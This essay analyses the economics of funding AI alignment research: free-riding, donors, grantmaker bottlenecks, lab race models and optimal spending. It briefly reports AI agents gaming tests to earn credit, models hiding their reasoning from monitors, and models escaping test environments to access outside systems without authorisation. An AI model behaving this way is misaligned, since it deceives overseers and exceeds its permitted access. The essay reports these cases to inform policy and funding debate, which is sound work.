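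*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models both private losses and shared danger. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks that earn them credit without doing useful work, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. This diversion lowers the firm's profit and raises the risk of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. In one version, firms can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. Each firm has a reason to protect its own profit, but ignores its effect on the shared risk because that effect is tiny.

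In Pinter's model, extra verification on its own may not make people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the reduction in diversion disappears. But a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

### Could research on deception become profitable?

People who expect labs to pay can reply that the bottom rows of the table will move up as models improve. A lab can't earn much from a model it thinks is too unsafe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough. Some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for their monitors. Research that solved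 these problems would give the labs new models to sell.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, an average of $5.6 billion a month. If releasing a stronger model would raise revenue by a tenth, each month of delay would cost the company $560 million in revenue, more than three times Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

But a lab can get around the delay without solving the problem. It could lower its standard for release, and employees at several leading labs told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. It could also keep the model for its own use, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating, although Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. And a lab earns the same revenue from a model that has only learned to pass the safety tests as from one that is safe. One researcher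 warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and if the lab can't tell which kind of model it has, the market can't reward it for making a safe one.

Timing is a further difficulty. The commercial motive is strongest once a lab has a powerful model that it can't release, but by then the model already exists and staff may be using it. Research that takes several years would have to begin before the revenue was in sight, as learning from human feedback did. (How far such research also makes models more capable, and so pays for itself in another way, is a separate question.)

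Sales figures could settle part of this. When one lab's agent misbehaves in public, researchers could compare its contract renewals with its rivals'. If customers switch to another lab, alignment has a private return. If they cut back on AI from every lab, the whole industry shares the damage, as Trout expects after a major accident, and the private return is small. A better test would offer similar customers the same model with and without extra alignment training and measure how much more they would pay for the safer version. But it would reveal little about deception, because customers can't observe it.

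For work on deceptive or superhuman systems, the labs' own decisions would be more informative. Starting such research years before a release depended on it, and continuing to fund it when money was short, would support the commercial view, unless a lab's leaders were simply accepting lower profits for the sake of safety. Cutting this longer-term research before work on reliability would suggest that alignment sells only where customers can see it. The labs' records of delayed releases would also help, by showing whether a lab fixed the fault it found or changed the standard.

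## The view that committed donors can fill the gap

Commercial demand gives labs little reason to pay for research on deception or on systems more capable than people. Philanthropists don't have to recover their costs, so they could pay for that work. In the five-lab example, the labs gave 10.9 and the optimum was 50. An outside donor could close the gap by giving about 39, if the labs kept giving the same amount. On this view, the number of free riders hardly matters as long as someone rich enough cares about the result.

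### When one payer is enough

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the whole cost of a public good. The study in the earlier example cost $10 million and was worth $4 million to each of five labs. If it were worth $12 million to one of them, that lab would pay for it and the other four would benefit for free.

A selfish billionaire would not do the same for humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of alignment research lowered the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. A donor who valued their own life at $10 billion would gain only $10 million from that. But the research would also save eight million lives on average, so a donor willing to pay $125 to save a stranger would think the research worth the full $1 billion. A very large company might have a selfish reason to pay, because the owners of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, who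 would lose all of it in the catastrophe, would gain $1.5 billion.

A single payer usually still provides too little. The lab with 120, for example, gave 12 when the optimum was 52. To reach the optimum, a donor must count the benefit to everyone else in full and have enough money to fund it.

### Giving for its own sake

In "Giving with Impure Altruism" (1989) and "Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods" (1990), James Andreoni offered a different reason to expect generosity. Donors in his models care about what they keep and about the total that everyone gives, but they also enjoy giving, a feeling Andreoni called a warm glow. A donor's own gift therefore enters the donor's preferences twice, once as part of the total and again on its own, where it acts like the private return in Cornes and Sandler's model of joint products.

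The earlier arithmetic therefore still applies. A modest warm glow could more than triple what five donors give, and a slightly stronger one could raise their giving to the optimum, if the glow itself isn't counted as a benefit. Warm glow also helps to explain why the smaller funders of AI safety keep giving, which the basic model could not explain.

But a donor who gives for the glow has less reason to ask what the gift achieves. In the extreme case, donors care only about the glow and the money they keep. If each has 100 and puts a weight of 0.05 on their own gift and 0.9 on the money they keep, each gives 5.3 whatever the others do, even if the research is useless. Such donors are reliable, but they may pick the cause that feels best to support, and they don't give more when the danger grows.

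### Finding a method and getting every lab to use it

The five-lab example adds up everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work that way. For a best-shot good, the amount available to everyone is the largest single contribution:

*G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ).

If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects the whole city. For a weakest-link good, the amount is the smallest contribution:

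*G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ).

If each household on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how much water gets in.

Finding an alignment method looks like a best-shot good. Learning from human feedback needed one successful team, and every lab could then use the published result. A donor who backs the right team could in principle provide the good alone. But nobody knows in advance which team that is, so total spending still matters. If each project has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, seven projects give a 52 percent chance of at least one success, and it takes 22 to reach 90 percent. A single breakthrough would also not be enough if alignment requires many partial fixes, or if methods that work on one lab's models fail on another's.

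People are also more tempted to free-ride on best-shot goods than on any other kind, because a contribution smaller than the largest one is wasted. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989). When people chose in turn, they free-rode least with a weakest-link good and most with a best-shot good, as predicted. So the best-shot argument supports relying on philanthropy only if some donor is willing to pay while everyone else waits.

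Getting labs to adopt a method is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least if one misaligned system could do worldwide harm. The fit isn't exact, because a lab with weak models may pose little danger however careless it is, and one lab's safe models might help contain another's unsafe ones. But where the weakest-link rule holds, each lab wants to be as careful as it expects the least careful lab to be, so it is a stable outcome for all of them to be careful or for all of them to be careless.

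Labs that trusted one another could settle on being careful, but they can't easily see what care costs their rivals. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link good whose contributors know only their own costs. They find that several equilibria remain possible and that even the best is inefficient. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about softer versions of the weakest-link and best-shot rules, in which contributions above the minimum or below the maximum still count. It finds that well-designed institutions can increase cooperation in either case.

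Donors who fund alignment research also depend on labs to adopt the results. Suppose research has a 90 percent chance of producing a method, and each of five labs independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting it. The chance that a method exists and all five labs use it is 53 percent. Raising the chance of discovery to 99 percent would lift this to 58 percent, while raising each lab's chance of adoption to 98 percent would lift it to 81 percent. Donors can make adoption cheaper by paying for open-source tools and tests, but they can't require a lab to use them.

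### What people do in public-goods games

Economists have watched people make this kind of choice in hundreds of laboratory games. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used a typical design in "Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments" (2000). Four people receive 20 tokens each and decide, without talking, how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so giving one brings the group 1.6 but costs the giver 0.6, and a purely selfish player would give nothing. Each player ends the round with 20 tokens if all four keep everything and 32 if all four give everything.

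John Ledyard's 1995 survey of such experiments found that people begin by giving 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. Giving then declines as the game repeats, and in the last round about 70 percent of players typically give nothing. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis covered 711 groups in 27 experiments and found average contributions of about 38 percent. People gave more when each token brought a higher return, when they could talk to one another, and when the same group stayed together.

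Fehr and Gächter then let players see what the others had given and pay to reduce the others' earnings. In groups that changed every round, average contributions rose from 19 to 58 percent. In groups that stayed together, contributions came close to the maximum by the end. Punishment costs both sides money, though, so a group can give more and still earn less, especially in the early rounds.

These results count against the prediction that nobody will give without compulsion. They also suggest that goodwill fades when free-riders go unpunished, which is a poor sign for voluntary agreements among labs. They are a much weaker guide to how much a particular billionaire or company will give. Players usually divide small sums that the experimenter has just handed them, and they know exactly what each token will return. Donors choose whether to fund alignment at all, and the few who provide most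 of the money probably care about it far more than a typical student cares about a shared pot. Donors can also talk to one another. Coefficient's giving has risen sixfold since 2024, but one unusually committed donor is weak evidence against the general pattern of fading contributions.

Wealth may lower the share of their money that donors give. In public goods games with unequal endowments, richer players contribute a smaller share of their endowment than poorer ones, and their share falls further as inequality grows. Firms are even harder to compare with players than individual donors are, because managers answer to investors and spend other people's money.

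### Whether money is still the scarce input

By 2026 some of the people who distribute this money argued that they could not spend it fast enough. Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 would come to $31 million to $62 million for each of them. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, regularly saw promising proposals there fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation had publicly named only three staff members for its programme on AI resilience.

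Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient describes the same problem in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and Coefficient had to extend an application deadline because too few people applied. FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient. It explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers whom trusted experts nominate, because it can't evaluate more.

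Good projects may be scarce too. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants for Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team was short of staff but also surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund proposals it had missed. Coefficient now looks for founders itself through *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and Manifund lists funding on offer from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

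Many applicants, however, receive no funding. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 projects. Reviewers screened out 143 projects, so poor applications may explain some of the rejections, but at least 58 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed also received nothing. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost less than $2 million. A smaller fund for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct or shut it down, supported eight of more than 100 applicants.

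The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience is evidence that projects appear when money is available. The fund planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round for 2026. After a second donor joined, it recommended $63 million across 115 grants. The round also ran into delays and complaints from its own evaluators, so administration remained a problem despite the extra money.

A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for that fund challenged Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good group can have a funding gap because it wants more than one donor, is waiting for Coefficient to investigate, has found new uses for money since its last grant, or has worthwhile projects that fall below Coefficient's standard.

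That last reason weakens the claim that money is no longer scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* states that Coefficient looks for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to a person with an income of $50,000. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.) A project that scored 1,000 would fall short but still be worth far more than its cost, so it should be funded under Samuelson's condition. Coefficient may be right to decline it if the money does more good elsewhere, but then money is scarce across its causes. Coefficient also tells prospective donors that total funding for AI safety is still too low, and that it can usually offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donors fund. It has an interest in attracting donors, but it would have no reason to tell them this if it had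 nothing left to fund.

Evidence from the job market is also mixed. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that staff time was its main constraint, yet Manifund found no open roles on its careers page in mid-October. Muehlhauser explained an earlier round by saying that a team can absorb only so many junior grantmakers before it needs more managers, and that may still apply. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, according to figures that Hazell quotes. So plenty of people want to enter the field, but there is a shortage of people whom funders and research groups already trust to work with little supervision.

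Some of the money donors announce also arrives late or not at all. By November, Manifund could find no awards from three Schmidt Sciences calls for AI safety research, though Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on two of them by the summer. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

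Coefficient's grant to Resolution shows that a committed donor can move quickly, but also that hiring can limit how much it gives. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on the organisation's hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities but won't match the equity that labs offer.

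Resolution also plans to pay for AI systems that do part of the theoretical work alongside human researchers. If the systems do it well, a donor could fund research without first finding as many scientists, and the shortage of people would limit research less, though someone would still have to judge the results.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Most of this money comes from very few people. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was also the second donor who joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he is providing $29 million of the $63 million, and he supports Lightcone Commons. There are therefore fewer independent decisions about whether to fund the field than there are funders.

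Alignment competes with other causes for these donors' money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and the couple's foundation would add $3.5 billion for global health. This suggests that they could afford to spend more on alignment if they thought the opportunities were good enough, but also that it isn't the only cause they want to fund.

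Supporters of philanthropy expect many new donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, explains that this figure covers every cause and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces what happened to the promised gifts. The company has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund. With employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares, the total was roughly $144 billion on 23 November. The seven founders have separately promised 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

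Little of this money is available yet. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for payments. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out each year. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

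No one has said what share will go to alignment research, either. The largest gifts that Canelakes lists from Anthropic so far are $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for fellowships that help nonprofits use AI. If a tenth of the $144 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $1.4 billion a year, nearly doubling this year's expected philanthropic total. Alignment research would still have to share that money with other safety work, such as security and training programmes.

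These sums also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, which opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how the field would cope if the leading labs lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI model's estimate of a 10 percent chance, but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would cut the $1.4 billion a year to less than $300 million. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz also hold large AI investments.

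Relying on AI wealth also creates a conflict of interest, since donors would be paying for research that might delay the products their fortunes depend on. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October that by default it would give away any stake it acquired by investing in AI companies, so that its policy grants would stay independent of their profits.

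Another person Chen consulted thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding would be much less valuable if AI had stalled. That holds if share prices fall because progress slows. But prices could also fall because competition wipes out the labs' profits while their models keep improving. Alignment research would then be as urgent as before, and donors would have far less to give.

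## The view that more research money may not buy more safety

Even unlimited donations would help only if research makes AI safer on balance. Labs may respond to better safety methods by developing AI faster, and the research may itself make models more capable. Preventing small failures may also remove the warnings that would have led companies and governments to act. If these effects are large enough, society has too little restraint or political action, and more research funding won't supply either.

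### Labs may use better safety to go faster

AI labs may respond to better safety research by moving faster, which could leave them in almost as much danger as before, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this effect among three labs. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The analysis covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that finishes this period early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

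Each lab therefore goes faster than would be best for the three together. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It also gains by taking the prize from a rival, although one of the three will win the prize at any pace. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's numbers are three labs, 0.25 percent, 0.075 and one half, which give about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent, because nobody could get ahead and they would count all of the danger.

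At the start, the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Forcing every lab to put 25 percent into safety lowers that chance only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent.

The labs race faster when they have to spend more on safety, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan's equations imply that the risk would have been about 46 percent without this increase, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. Most of the remaining risk comes from the speed at which the labs were already going. Gan finds that a similar share of the gain, 26 to 34 percent, is lost when safety research becomes more productive, as it might if donors paid for methods that every lab could use. In this model, safety research still reduces the risk substantially.

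The inputs are illustrative. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months a full-speed takeoff takes come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much an early arrival is worth, so Gan chose a value that makes the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. If arriving early mattered half as much, they would choose 8 percent, and the risk would be 49 percent even without extra safety research. The model also ignores revenue from customers. Labs that put 25 percent into safety research and 75 percent into capability research have no computing power left to serve customers, and real labs would be reluctant to go that far.

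Race models of this kind go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team in their model has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, each chooses

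*s* = μ / (*en*),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ is the highest possible capability, and *e* is the teams' enmity, which is 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Information can make things worse. If the two teams knew each other's capabilities, the chance would be 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions.

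Safety in this model comes only from giving up speed, so the model can't show what would happen if research let developers take precautions with less delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar gap because it takes the rate of safety learning as given. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the racing itself. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their taste for risk. But the participants could not fund safety research, so the experiment did not test whether better safety would make them go faster.

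Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and give oversight to an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work, but the model can't predict how well they will do that.

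A pledge by one lab to slow down would achieve little more. If one lab almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow down. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

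### Some safety research makes models more capable

Safety research can make a model more useful without changing its underlying abilities, as learning from human feedback has done. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment problems may hold back capability development, because uncontrollable systems are of little use for automated research. If so, solving those problems would speed up development.

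The worst case is research that fixes everyday faults but not rare, catastrophic ones. Few people would buy a household robot that sometimes injured its owner. If a simple fix stopped the injuries, the manufacturer could sell the robot and use the revenue to build more capable versions, even if the fix would fail on those. Without the fix, the manufacturer might have to wait for a better method.

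In Gan's model, finishing the takeoff a month sooner at the racing pace raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent. By this rough estimate, a safety method that speeds up every lab by a month would have to lower the risk by more than two percentage points in other ways to be worth having.

It is hard to tell which research has this side effect. The best-known evidence is about the tests researchers use to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety tests. The correlation between the capability score and MT-Bench, which they classed as a test of alignment with human preferences, was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge,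 and 0.78 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that researchers use to study the supervision of advanced AI.

A lab could therefore raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On other tests, more capable models scored worse. They were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (a correlation of −0.67) and behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour (−0.50).

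Newer tests of how models behave show a weaker connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had counted the same kind of rating as a measure of alignment, so the strength of the connection depends heavily on how alignment is defined. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, the correlation between capability and misalignment results shrank from 0.45 to 0.16 in absolute size when the audit grew from 21 models to 40, though the uncertainty was large enough that the original figure could still be right. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation was close to zero.

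These results suggest that safe behaviour doesn't automatically come with greater capability, so someone has to work on it. They don't show whether that work speeds up AI, because a correlation across finished models can't isolate the effect of one research project. Researchers could test this directly by applying a safety method to some copies of a model, comparing their abilities with those of unmodified copies, and estimating how much sooner the lab could release the improved version.

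*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an alignment fund that would support only projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured as Ren and colleagues do, is below a threshold. The threshold could be looser if deployment were far off or if the research added a lot of safety for each unit of acceleration. It should be stricter if much safety work remained. Such a rule makes sense, but the measure has the same weakness as the audits. A project could score well on it and still help a lab release a dangerous model sooner.

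### Fewer failures may mean less action

When an AI system fails in public, companies fear losing customers and governments come under pressure to act. Both then put more effort into safety, failures become rarer, and the pressure fades. Research that prevents failures may therefore replace safety work that companies and governments would have done in response. This differs from ordinary crowd-out, in which a company cuts its budget because someone else has already paid for the work.

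Suppose that AI would cause 100 visible failures a year if nobody worked on safety, and that each unit of safety work prevents one. Suppose also that companies and governments do four units of work for every failure that still happens. Without donors, they will settle at 80 units, with 20 failures a year. If donors then pay for 10 units, companies and governments will cut their own work to 72 units, and 18 failures will remain. Total work rises from 80 to 82 units, so eight of the donors' ten units replace work that companies and governments would have done. More generally, if companies and governments do *k* units for each remaining failure, a unit from donors adds only 1/(1 + *k*) of a unit to the total.

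Some people go further and think that preventing small failures could do harm. A failure serves as a warning only while people can still recover from it, and if later systems could take control from people, a failure might be permanent. On this view, it is better for small failures to happen early, while they can still lead to a law or a treaty. Preventing failures becomes much more important once AI is powerful enough to take control.

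The argument doesn't apply to research that leaves today's failures as visible as before. Examples include ambitious work on aligning systems far more capable than current ones and research on treaty verification, such as ways for one country to check that another isn't secretly training a forbidden model.

The events of 2026 give the argument some support. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. The White House accord that followed specifically asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures. It also mentions a newspaper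 report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, the public failures prompted more action than the internal warnings had.

But the government's response was mild. The accord created no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". If failures prompt so little action, *k* is small and donors' research replaces little. The accord mentions possible laws, so stronger measures may follow, but a donor who holds back research in the hope of them is gambling. People may get hurt in the meantime, and nobody can ensure that the first serious failure will be small.

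Some research also produces warnings. If an evaluator catches a model deceiving its overseers in a test and publishes the result, governments have a reason to act before anyone is harmed. In the example, this would raise the number of failures people see without raising the number that happen, so others would do more work.

### Why a slowdown would still need research

People who doubt the value of research funding often prefer slower development, but whether a slowdown ends safely depends on what researchers have learned by then. In Gan's model, delay is valuable only because safety knowledge accumulates. Without that learning, extra months would prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan assumes that half of the initial learning needs no dedicated computing power, which makes delay look useful even when labs do little safety research.

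The table compares several rules in the model. Gan does not report the case that combines a short delay with more safety research, so the risk shown for that case comes from solving the paper's equations, as do the 16 months in the second row.

| Rule for all three labs | Safety share | Capability research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
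| More safety research | 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Delay of at most 12 months | 5% | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 12-month delay and more safety research | 25% | 7.7% | 30 months | 16% |
| Best common pace | 5% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

More safety research alone, or a year's delay alone, leaves a risk of about one half. Together they reduce it to 16 percent, partly because the rule on speed stops labs from using the extra safety to race. Additional research becomes almost redundant only if the labs nearly stop capability research for years. Then raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 5.8 to 4.1 percent. The model therefore strongly supports limits on speed, but is only a weak reason to stop funding research unless a very long slowdown is likely.

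The value of safety research also depends on restraint in AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI in their safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research evaluates risks, which is far less useful if nobody can hold back a model that fails.

The objections are strongest against work that makes current products more reliable, because it helps labs sell their models, it reduces visible failures, and labs have the most reason to fund it themselves. Methods for controlling AI precisely carry another risk, since they would also help malicious users get what they want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises this problem and suggests that robustness research could reduce it, but leaves the question open. The objections are weaker against research on deception in future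 systems, provided that labs don't treat an early result as permission to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

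## How much spending would be optimal?

Samuelson's condition defines the right level of spending but doesn't give a figure. The main attempt to estimate one is Stanford economist Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which asks how much the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Its average estimate is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

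When US agencies write rules on roads or pollution, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

### Jones's rule

In the model, one person decides for everybody how to divide income between consumption and mitigation, which means anything that lowers the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much in enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life:

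u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Here *c* is consumption, *x* is spending on mitigation, and u′(c) is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The risk that remains after spending *x* is δ(x), and βV is the present value of life after the danger has passed. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × u′(c) gives

x / c = η × δ × v.

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of remaining life divided by consumption. So people should spend more if spending reduces the risk more effectively, if the risk is greater, or if their remaining life is worth more relative to their consumption.

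Jones makes a rough estimate using deliberately low values, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so optimal spending on mitigation is at least 1.8 percent of consumption.

### The full calibration

The elasticity is a guess, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to money:

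δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)ᴳ).

At the baseline, the risk without any mitigation (δ₀) is 1 percent, and the danger is ten years away. Unlimited spending could remove half of the risk (φ), and total spending of one year's GDP (*G* = 1) would eliminate half of that removable part (ξ). In ten years, an American who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the risk without mitigation is only 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent.

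Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs, because even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending is also zero if the risk is 0.1 percent or if mitigation is a fifth as effective.

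None of these figures counts future generations. If Jones adds a future population as large as today's, the baseline rises to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without considering the distant future.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The 15.8 percent figure fails a simple check. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent in the baseline case. That would cost about $85,000 per American, but at $10 million per life, the reduction is worth only $25,000 for each person. Even the first dollars, which achieve more than the average dollar, return only about 41 cents each, so on these assumptions the optimal amount to spend is zero.

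The rule mixes units. Its *x* and *c* are totals for the whole ten-year period, but the 180 compares the value of a life with a single year of consumption. Measured against ten years of consumption, it should be 18. The model therefore counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Correcting the same error in the rough answer lowers it from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent a year. Jones's introduction does spread the $100,000 over two decades, which gives about 5 percent of GDP a year, but that figure is the value of removing the whole risk and doesn't account for how well spending works.

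The table shows the effect of counting every year's cost. The right-hand column and both entries for risks of 5 and 10 percent come from solving Jones's equation again.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, one year's cost | Best share of GDP, every year's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
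| A year's GDP removes 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| An equally large future population counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Most of the 10 million simulations would now give zero as well. The case for very large spending holds only for people who think the danger is well above 1 percent (about 2.4 percent is enough if the other inputs stay the same). Many people do, and the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025) that such answers are sensitive to framing and that people are bad at judging small probabilities. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey was written from the viewpoint of people already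 worried about extinction.

### Where free-riding enters

Jones's decision-maker receives the whole benefit of mitigation because they stand for everyone. A real person who pays alone receives one part in *N*, where *N* is the number of people protected. Their own spending barely moves the total, so the rule becomes

x / c = (η / N) × δ × v.

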